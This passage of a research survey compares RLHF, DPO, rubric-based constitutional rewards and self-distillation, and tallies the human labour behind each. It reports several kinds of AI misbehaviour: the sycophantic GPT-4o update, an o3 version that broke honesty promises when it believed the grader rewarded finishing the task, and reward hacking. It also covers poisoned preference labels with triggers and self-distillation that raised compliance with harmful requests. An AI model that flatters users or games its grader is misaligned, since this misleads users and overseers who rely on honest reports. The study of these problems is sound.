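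The researchers tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They trained small models to prefer four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the separate reward models were still right 100% of the time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time because they favored the reworded disagreements.

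Few real datasets repeat the same eight answers, so this experiment exaggerates the problem. In a more realistic test on UltraFeedback, separate reward models still did better than implicit rewards on paraphrased and translated answers. But on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit rewards did as well or better. The advantage of a separate reward model is clearest when familiar content is reworded or translated.

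Razin and colleagues also tested whether the implicit reward performs poorly because the policy must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. They used a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more than the separate reward model's 98.0%, even though the policy produced no correct routes. So a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, which is evidence against part of the explanation that Swamy and colleagues favored for the advantage of reward models. The result leaves open whether a policy needs more labels to write well.

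The accuracy gap affects training when a developer wants to use prompts that nobody has labeled. Lin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with DPO, which raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then ran two more rounds on new prompts, using a reward to choose the best and worst of the model's answers. The win rate reached 11.1% with DPO's implicit reward and 13.9% with a separate reward model trained on the original labels.

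Methods based on principles can have a language model rank the answers instead. In a 2025 test by Malik and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 on RewardBench 2, while the best reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the order may have changed.

A developer can also reuse a reward model to rank the next policy's answers. This works well, as reward models from many families successfully ranked answers for the Tülu model. For reinforcement learning, however, Malik and colleagues advise using a good reward model's recipe to train a new one from a model in the policy's own family. The developer then mostly reuses the preference data, which a DPO developer also has.

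### Turning a constitution into adjustable weights

A reward model's score does not show why a response was rated high or low. *From Constitutions to Control* addresses this by building the reward from many separate scores, each for a behavior described in words.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, which they refined over several rounds. Each item describes one behavior and has its own scale. A higher score must always mean more of that behavior, so overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items.

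Some behaviors are hard to recognize in a single answer. Praise for a poem, for example, may be sincere or sycophantic. To detect sycophancy or discrimination, the grader therefore removes the user's opinion or the demographic details from the prompt, gets a new answer and checks whether the model's judgement has changed.

Many items rarely applied to the planned experiments, so the researchers used 89 of them. The reward is the weighted sum

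$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{89} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the answer's score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is the item's weight. To find starting weights, they gave the model they were about to train the full constitution and had it rank sets of answers. They then fitted the weights that best predicted these rankings. To change the model's behavior, they adjusted a few weights, selected the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. They did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

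In one experiment, researchers increased the weight on making conservative arguments and reduced the weight on making liberal ones by the same amount. Training used 1,000 questions from 18 areas of US politics. The models' answers became more conservative, both on new questions from these areas and on questions from seven areas left out of training. Across all settings, Gemma and Qwen covered at least as wide a political range as the existing models used for comparison.

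In another experiment, they increased the weight on four items related to helpfulness. The models became more helpful but also more harmful. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen requests for which the more helpful of two existing answers was also the less safe one. Adjusting the weight let them choose how to balance helpfulness against safety, but did not remove the trade-off.

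The rubric also limited how much the reward could learn from biased labels. The researchers altered a growing share of preference labels to favor stereotypical job recommendations, such as steering women toward jobs held mostly by women. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also showed it in movie recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric hardly changed, because its discrimination item measures unequal treatment but not which gender benefits.

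The same restriction is a weakness when the rubric omits something important, because nobody can adjust a behavior that the rubric has no item for. The policies also learned from a fixed set of answers, so the experiments did not include the hardest test, which is whether a policy will find new answers that exploit errors in the scoring. Each setting had only one training run, and some fine-tuned models followed instructions less well than the originals.

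### Is a written policy easier to control?

Some researchers would say that removing the reward model increases control. A reward model's standards are buried in millions or billions of parameters, while anyone can read a written policy and propose a change. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes a constitution as something people can read, cite and argue with, and proposes a process for the public to revise one over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly describes written principles as easier to audit and revise. This helps people specify what a model should do, especially those outside the company that trains it.

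However, a reader cannot tell from the text what training will reward. Anthropic's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet when Gemma ranked answers with the full constitution in its context, the weight fitted to sycophancy was positive, so the reward would have encouraged it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so the same text produced different incentives with different judges. The researchers discovered this only because sycophancy had its own weight. When they replaced that weight with a penalty, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. SELF-ALIGN also broke its own principles at times, which shows that a readable rule does not guarantee the behavior.

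Some of this gap is unavoidable, because general principles need interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that rules or principles meant to guide future behavior will always be vague. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers replaced a detailed constitution with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was still fairly well aligned and recognized harmful content better than an RLHF model. This result is encouraging for short constitutions, but it also suggests that much of the standard comes from the model's own understanding of what is good, which a reader cannot find in the text.

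Editing a principle may also have less effect than its author expects. *C3AI* (2025) found large differences in how well principles from the same constitution served their intended objective. It also cut a list of 185 principles to 14, partly by removing redundant ones. When several principles overlap, deleting one may change very little.

An edit can also affect behavior it doesn't mention. In the study of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution described earlier, the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected the other. Adjusting weights looks more precise in *From Constitutions to Control*, though not perfectly so. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but increasing the weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially versions of Gemma that the researchers had made very conservative. They tested only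 a few of the 89 weights. Adjusting a reward can have side effects too, as with the length penalty that made a Llama model overconfident.

The researchers conclude that their weights balance helpfulness and harm more precisely than high-level principles alone. That is plausible, since weights can change in small steps, which is usually not possible with the wording of a principle. But they did not train a model on an edited constitution for comparison, so their experiments do not measure how much precision the weights add.

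## Which approach holds up better under pressure?

Neither approach is more robust in every respect. Training too hard on preference data eventually makes answers worse with or without a reward model, though DPO on fixed pairs tends to get worse more than methods that generate new answers. A separate reward model handles familiar content in new words better, but not new subjects. In theory, DPO is more robust than RLHF to some attacks on its training data. Self-distillation can work without preference labels, but repeating it can undo a model's safety training.

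### Over-optimization with a reward model

When a policy trains against a reward model, its answers usually improve at first. If training continues, their scores keep rising while their true quality falls, because the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Measuring it with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a large reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimized policies against the smaller models, and measured true quality with the gold model. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

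$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20. By a divergence of 100 it has dropped to 0.79, and by 148 the policy is no better than when it started.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any sooner.

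The KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on true quality was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

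As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted this curve well when win rate replaced the gold score. Policies with a small $\beta$, which allows more movement, reached their highest win rates after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated first.

IPO was less prone to the problem. Its loss is $(z-1)^2$, where $z$ is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, so widening the difference beyond 1 increases the loss. DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the difference becomes.

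Once the researchers accounted for model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training measurements were of little use for detecting over-optimization. Correcting for length did not prevent it.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little a set of preference pairs determines about the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives each a third of the probability. Two labelers compare A with B and disagree. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each does this, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C the other 98%, though nobody has judged C. In RLHF, the second policy would incur a KL penalty of about $0.99\beta$, so training would favor it only if the reward model scored C highly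 enough.

In another test, the researchers trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Methods that generate new answers also over-optimize, but less severely. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer an explanation. Let $g$ be the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. While $\beta g$ is small, DPO's loss on a pair is approximately

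$$0.69-\frac{\beta g}{2}+\frac{\beta^2g^2}{8}$$

The middle term widens the gap and the last term limits it. If the current policy wrote both answers, the last term acts, on average, like a KL penalty. But if the reference model wrote them and the policy has since moved away from that model, the last term no longer acts this way. Instead, it tends to lower the probability of both answers and shift that probability to answers no one has labeled.

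Their remedy weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write the two answers in it, compared with the reference model. If the policy is half as likely as the reference model to write each answer, the pair counts a quarter as much. A limit on the weights keeps training stable. Reweighting reduced over-optimization in their experiments, especially with a small $\beta$, and it needs no new answers. But reweighting old pairs can't show whether the policy's new answers are good.

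### Why a preferred answer can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has brought the chosen answer's log-ratio to −2 and the rejected one's to −12. The gap is 10 and the loss is 0.31, the same as if the log-ratios were +5 and −5. But with a log-ratio of −2, the policy is only 14% as likely as the reference model to write the answer that people preferred. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be better or worse.

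Besides the wording the two answers often share, one reason is that many words in a fluent answer are already nearly certain given the words before them. Training can hardly make these words more likely, but it can lower the rejected answer's probability almost without limit.

The usual preparation for DPO adds another reason. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first. If that model then writes such answers exactly as often as they occur in the data, their average log-ratio under the trained policy is

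$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the policy lowers this average.

A moderate fall in the probability of the chosen answers is therefore not a sign of failure. In the summarization experiments, win rates at first improved as this probability fell, and dropped only after it had fallen further. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) nevertheless lists the fall among DPO's failure modes and suggests IPO or stronger regularization as remedies. ORPO also counteracts it, because part of its loss directly raises the probability of the chosen answers.

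A separate reward model does not have this problem when it learns from the pairs. Its scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so lowering one answer's score does not automatically raise another's.

### How far a set of labels can take a model

Over-optimization sets in sooner when there are fewer labels, and a 2026 result describes the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat alignment as choosing a good answer from many after seeing comparisons between some of them. The true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $K$, the average improvement cannot exceed

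$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second quantity comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ answers. About $2pM$ of these, a fraction $p$, are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. Even the largest of $n$ values drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean.

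With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the logarithm is 6.4, so the improvement cannot exceed $3.6\sigma$, even if the divergence is allowed to go above 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to $4.2\sigma$, at a divergence of 8.7. A developer should therefore let the policy move further as the dataset grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its size.

The limit applies to DPO as well as RLHF because the proof doesn't restrict how the policy uses the comparisons. The proof assumes that the developer chose the pairs without knowing their scores, so methods that choose pairs during training might do better. It also assumes that a label gives no information about answers outside the comparison, whereas real reward models generalize.

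The formula still closely fitted experiments with real reward models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. With constants fitted to the data, the formula's general shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true quality, including when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues used the reward models to select or reweight existing answers, so the experiments do not test the formula on DPO or on a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

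### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

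OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning against several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and, among other changes, altered how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

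A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the clicks favor the flattering answer by two points. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or any test of the new signal in isolation, so it is uncertain how much the clicks contributed to the problem.

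The checks before release also failed. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But those user trials relied partly on the same kind of clicks used in training, so they were unlikely to expose a bias in those clicks. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

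OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests and said that problems with a model's behavior could now block a release.

The case shows that reward signals can go wrong, but not that methods without a reward model hold up better. A model trained on the same clicks with KTO would learn the same bias, with no other reward signal to counteract it. DPO can also increase sycophancy, as it did in Olmo 3. With separate reward signals, a developer who discovers the problem can at least reduce the weight of the one causing it and train again.

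### Models that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. A grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a reward model or an automatic test. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model with this strategy behaves just like a well-aligned one.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what its developer values. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other read the reverse. The researchers then measured whose preference each copy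 followed. They chose fine-tuning over the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt or might realize that it was being tested.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, but it can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

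| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest otherwise. A developer who tested it only when it held that belief would have concluded that training had improved it.

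In 14 coding tests, the researchers also gave the grader arbitrary style preferences, such as double quotation marks. On average, later versions of the models more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, though the trend's strength varied by test. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

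Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for versions that others had already trained to cheat on tests.

Replacing a learned reward model with automatic checks is unlikely to solve this, since the documents in the promise test described an automatic grader for tasks with checkable answers. Ordinary DPO might give a model fewer chances to learn about its grader, because nothing scores the model's own attempts during training. But Højmark and colleagues studied models trained with reinforcement learning, so their results do not show whether DPO avoids the problem.

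*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these methods share a weakness. Human judges, AI judges and automatic checks each reduce a complicated goal to a simple signal, which can give a good answer and a bad one the same score. For example, a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem cannot distinguish a sound argument from an invented one that ends with the right number. The paper includes DPO among the methods that can push a policy toward answers whose faults the signal misses.

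### New wording and new subjects

Implicit rewards often fail when familiar answers are reworded. Razin and colleagues explain this by looking at which parts of the network change during training.

A separate reward model multiplies the network's internal representation of an answer, $h(y)$, by a set of weights. If training changes only those weights, one step on a preference pair changes another answer's score in proportion to

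$$h(y)\cdot\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the representations are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No", (0.9, 0.1) for "Absolutely" and (−0.8, 0.2) for "Never". After a training step that favors "Yes" over "No", the score of "Absolutely" rises by 1.8 units and the score of "Never" falls by 1.6. The reward model correctly ranks "Absolutely" above "Never" without having trained on either word.

An implicit reward depends on the language model's output weights, which are separate for each token. With one-word answers, the difference in implicit reward between "Yes" and "No" depends only on the output weights for those two words. Training on that pair therefore does not change the weights for "Absolutely" and "Never", and their implicit rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simplified case accuracy on unseen words stays at 50%, however well the network represents their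 meaning.

Their more realistic test used general chat data from UltraFeedback and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They repeated it with mathematics data. The table gives the average accuracy at picking the better of two answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
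| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap was largest on mathematics from another benchmark, where the subject is the same but the answers look different. There, the separate reward models were almost perfect, while the implicit rewards barely beat guessing. The gap disappeared on new pairs from the mathematics dataset itself.

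The separate reward models had no advantage over the implicit rewards on subjects outside their training data. After training on chat, the implicit rewards were almost 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code, a gap the researchers leave for future work to explain. After training on mathematics, neither kind judged chat and code much better than chance.

These figures measure how well a reward ranks answers, not how well a policy writes them, so a developer who uses DPO but never ranks answers with the implicit reward may not notice the weakness. However, Razin and colleagues suggest that learning from surface wording could be one reason DPO policies often do worse than RLHF policies.

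Separate reward models also gave larger differences between scores, after adjusting for scale. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that larger differences help reinforcement learning make progress.

### Poisoned preference data

A developer who downloads a preference dataset or collects votes from the public cannot be sure that every label was given honestly. Earlier experiments showed that attackers can influence a model by changing labels or adding pairs of their own. Some attacks also plant a trigger, so the model misbehaves only when a certain word appears.

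Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, compared RLHF and DPO mathematically. Their attacker wants the trained model to behave like a target policy and adds as few false pairs as possible. DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RLHF does, and this tendency grows stronger the further the target is from the reference model. DPO may therefore be harder to push into behavior very unlike the original model's. This is less reassuring if the attacker wants only a small change, such as a slight bias toward one company's products.

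The analysis favors the attacker in some ways, since it assumes the attacker knows the full training process and can construct almost any pair. It also uses simple models whose scores are weighted sums of features. The proofs add a penalty to ordinary DPO for moving the policy's parameters away from the reference model's, and this penalty may account for some of DPO's resistance.

Random labeling errors do less harm than a coordinated attack. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, random label noise lowers the guaranteed improvement by a constant factor but does not change how that improvement grows with the number of comparisons.

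The form of the reward can matter more than whether it is separate from the policy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, policies trained with ordinary reward models learned a bias that researchers added to the labels, while policies trained with a fixed list of described behaviors hardly changed.

### Repeated self-distillation

Self-distillation can misalign a model without any bad labels. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with models that refused or safely answered all of 20 harmful requests. They added a short, harmless text to the model's context, had the model answer a request, and trained it to answer the same way without the text. The updated model then became the teacher for the next step, and this repeated over many passes through the requests.

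Nothing in the added text encouraged the models to comply, and their first answers were all safe. But they gradually began to comply with harmful requests, including ones outside the training set. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31% to as much as 97% in Qwen3 14B, and from 26% to 94% in Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. The models' performance on mathematics and instruction-following tests remained intact, so a developer who tracked only those abilities would have missed the change.

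Those figures come from training in which the teacher wrote the answers. When the student wrote them, compliance still rose, but to at most 73%. In a more realistic version, a simulated user gave friendly feedback and accepted the model's refusals. Qwen3 14B's compliance then reached 64% when the teacher wrote the answers and 55% when the student did.

The researchers suspect that the added text slightly changes how an answer begins and that repetition amplifies the change. The trained models differed from the originals mostly in the first few words of their answers. Earlier research found that safety training also acts mainly on those words, where an answer starts to either refuse or help. The explanation also fits the results by model size. Larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, and compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the largest Qwen3 model tested (32 billion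 parameters) but not at all in the smallest.

The reported figures are close to a worst case. Models trained this way for long enough produce nonsense, so the researchers discarded those versions and reported the remaining one that scored as most harmful on a separate set of questions. Randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the problem, but the researchers found particular harmless requests that did.

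Distilling a safety policy differs in that the text added in SELF-ALIGN and PolicyAlign describes how the model should behave, so each correction has a purpose. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used text that discouraged the model from helping, compliance fell or stayed about the same. SELF-ALIGN also returns to the original pre-trained model for each round of fine-tuning, which prevents small shifts from accumulating. PolicyAlign updates its teacher, but slowly, and its final models gave fewer unsafe responses than the originals.

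The risk is greater when a developer runs self-distillation in a long loop for another purpose, such as improving a model's style or learning from user feedback. The training loss in these experiments included no penalty for moving away from the original model, and no outside judge checked the answers during training.

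## How should the human work behind each approach be counted?

Hours of work are the best single measure of human effort, provided the developer lists four kinds separately: work done directly for the model, work inherited from earlier models and datasets, work repeated at each update, and checking. Published comparisons usually count only training examples or labels. These counts make methods without human labels appear to need almost no human effort, even when they depend on a lot of it elsewhere.

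### What SELF-ALIGN's 300 lines leave out

SELF-ALIGN uses fewer than 300 lines of human-written text. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the annotations used to build other assistants of the time, including the open 2023 chatbots Koala, OpenAssistant and Dolly-V2.

| Assistant | Reported annotations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 77,000 | Users and hired annotators |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | An OpenAI model |
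| Vicuna | 70,000 | Users and ChatGPT |
| Koala | 472,000 | People and other models |
| OpenAssistant | 161,000 | Annotators |
| Dolly-V2 | 15,000 | Annotators |
| Dromedary (SELF-ALIGN) | Fewer than 300 lines | People |

These figures count different things. InstructGPT's total includes about 31,000 prompts that nobody labeled. A model wrote Alpaca's examples using Self-Instruct, which starts from 175 human-written instructions. SELF-ALIGN also uses Self-Instruct to generate questions, and it adds 20 further prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples to those 175 instructions, for 216 items in all. If only human writing counts, Alpaca needed less than Dromedary. Counting machine-written examples too would mean including all of Dromedary's generated questions and answers in its total.

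Sun and colleagues' narrower claim is more defensible. Dromedary, unlike Alpaca and Vicuna, did not build on the human work behind OpenAI's assistants. But it did reuse the 175 instructions from the Self-Instruct project, so only 41 of its 216 items were new.

A line of principles can also take far longer to produce than a label. Sun and colleagues do not report how long they spent brainstorming their principles. Ouyang and colleagues give a rare example of the time spent on a short text. They wanted a good introductory prompt for GPT-3 to make their comparison with InstructGPT fair. Two researchers each spent an hour experimenting and proposed two prompts, and the team used one of the four. That prompt took two hours of work, the same as 40 comparisons at three minutes each.

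### Items, hours, money and bits

Labeled items are easy to count, but the total doesn't distinguish careful labels from careless ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this difference matters. The researchers, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, trained a family of reward models on 26 million preference pairs. In one experiment, the same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set.

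| What annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also notes by a language model on what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 3.2 points |

The starting score was 71.0. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance, but the largest is well above 0.6 points.

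Hours are a better measure of the burden on people, but few developers publish them. Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, which comes to between 78,000 and 117,000 labels. Elsewhere, the paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000 human-verified pairs, which may be several times the real number. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes, so 100,000 labels could have taken anywhere from about 280 to 8,300 hours.

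Measuring human work in money partly accounts for skill, because experts charge more. At the paper's estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000. But prices also depend on where annotators live, and they exclude unpaid work, such as the pairs that some of the paper's authors labeled. InstructGPT's customers wrote most of the prompts for its two later stages, and their time would not appear in a labeling budget either.

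Information theory offers another unit, the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison therefore carries at most one bit, and noise reduces this. Suppose each label has a probability $q=0.84$ of matching the majority's view. Two labelers would then agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, and each label would carry

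$$1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\approx 0.37\ \text{bits}$$

At that rate, 20,000 comparisons contain at most about 7,300 bits. SELF-ALIGN's principle on ethics has about 180 characters. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so 16 principles of that length contain about 2,900 bits. The comparisons outnumber the principles 1,250 to 1 but contain only about 2.5 times as much information.

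Bits do not measure effort or importance. Adding the word "not" to a principle can reverse its meaning while hardly changing its length. A principle also works only because the model has already learned what words such as "harmful" mean. Sun and colleagues conclude that, because their principles contain few bits, a wider group of people should examine them thoroughly.

### Does human data cost more than computation?

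In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as computation in 2024. They added up the estimated revenues of major labeling vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the combined reported training costs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

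The two totals cover different activities. Vendors' revenue comes from all their customers and includes overheads and profit. The computing total covers only the final training run of each listed model and excludes earlier experiments and the cost of building data centers.

Epoch AI, a research group, has firmer evidence on those experiments. It compared spending at three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research computing costs when preparing to sell shares. Final training runs accounted for less than half of that spending at all three. If the same was true of the companies in Zhu and Kang's estimate, the ratio of labeling to computing costs falls from 3.1 to less than 1.6. If final runs made up less than 32% of the spending, computing cost more than labeling.

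Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor, whose annualized revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. Mercor's increase is too small to explain 88-fold growth in a total that also includes Scale AI's revenue of about $870 million. The factor of 88 may instead be an average of the companies' separate growth rates. They do not expect such growth to continue.

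Zhu and Kang's two case studies rely on a guessed price of $100 per example. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning, which would cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on computation. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 examples, which would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computation. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computation in both cases at $10 per example.

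At Skywork's highest price of $0.70, however, the MiniMax examples would cost $98,000, about a fifth as much as the computation. That price is probably too low, because writing a hard problem with a verified answer takes much longer than comparing two answers. Still, the comparison depends on the assumed price, and Zhu and Kang's $100 applies only if people made the examples. MiniMax's report does not establish that they did.

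These estimates also cover all human data, including expert-written problems for reasoning models, so they are a poor guide to how much a developer would save by dropping preference labels.

### Work inherited from other models

A method that collects no new labels can still depend on the human work behind its starting model, its judge or an older dataset, as PolicyAlign and SALMON showed. Wu and colleagues also relied on safety rules that people had written for other purposes.

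ALMA avoided outside models, but it too relied on earlier human work. Yasunaga and colleagues took its 5,000 instruction examples from an existing public dataset. The only human data produced for the project were 4,000 ratings, for which people scored two answers to each of 2,000 prompts from 0 ("unusable") to 10 ("outstanding").

All these methods rely on the text used for pre-training. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write this text from scratch. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a trillion words would take about 556 million hours and cost $2.1 billion. For the 64 models they studied, the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training.

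They chose these assumptions to keep the estimate low. At the same rates, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. But the estimate is a replacement cost, which no developer paid, and Kandpal and Raffel use it to argue that writers deserve compensation.

How much inherited work to count, such as the labeling behind a public dataset, depends on the purpose of the count. A developer planning a budget can leave it out, because reusing a dataset takes no new labeling hours. Adding the dataset's hours to every project that uses it would also count the same work many times. But inherited work matters when judging a claim that a method can align a model without human feedback, because the method may fail without that work. A count of human work should therefore list inherited sources without adding their hours to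 the total.

### A ledger of human work

The table applies this to four approaches. In it, RLHF and DPO use human labels, and self-distillation starts from written rules, as in SELF-ALIGN and PolicyAlign.

| Approach | Direct work | Inherited work | Repeated at each model update | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Labeling instructions, written answers, comparisons | Pre-training text; any reused datasets | New comparisons of the current model's answers | Auditing labels, testing the reward model, rating final answers |
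| DPO | Same as RLHF | Same as RLHF | Same as RLHF, if the developer wants fresh pairs | Auditing labels, rating final answers |
| AI feedback | Instructions or principles for the judge | Human labels behind the judge and often the policy | Revised instructions | Comparing AI labels with human ones, rating final answers |
| Self-distillation | Rules and any worked examples | Pre-training text; often an aligned starting model and a model that writes prompts | Revised rules | Looking for side effects, rating final answers |

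Direct work should include failed drafts and the time people spent noticing problems. For example, SALMON added three principles to counter reward hacking, but counting only those principles leaves out the work of finding the faults they address.

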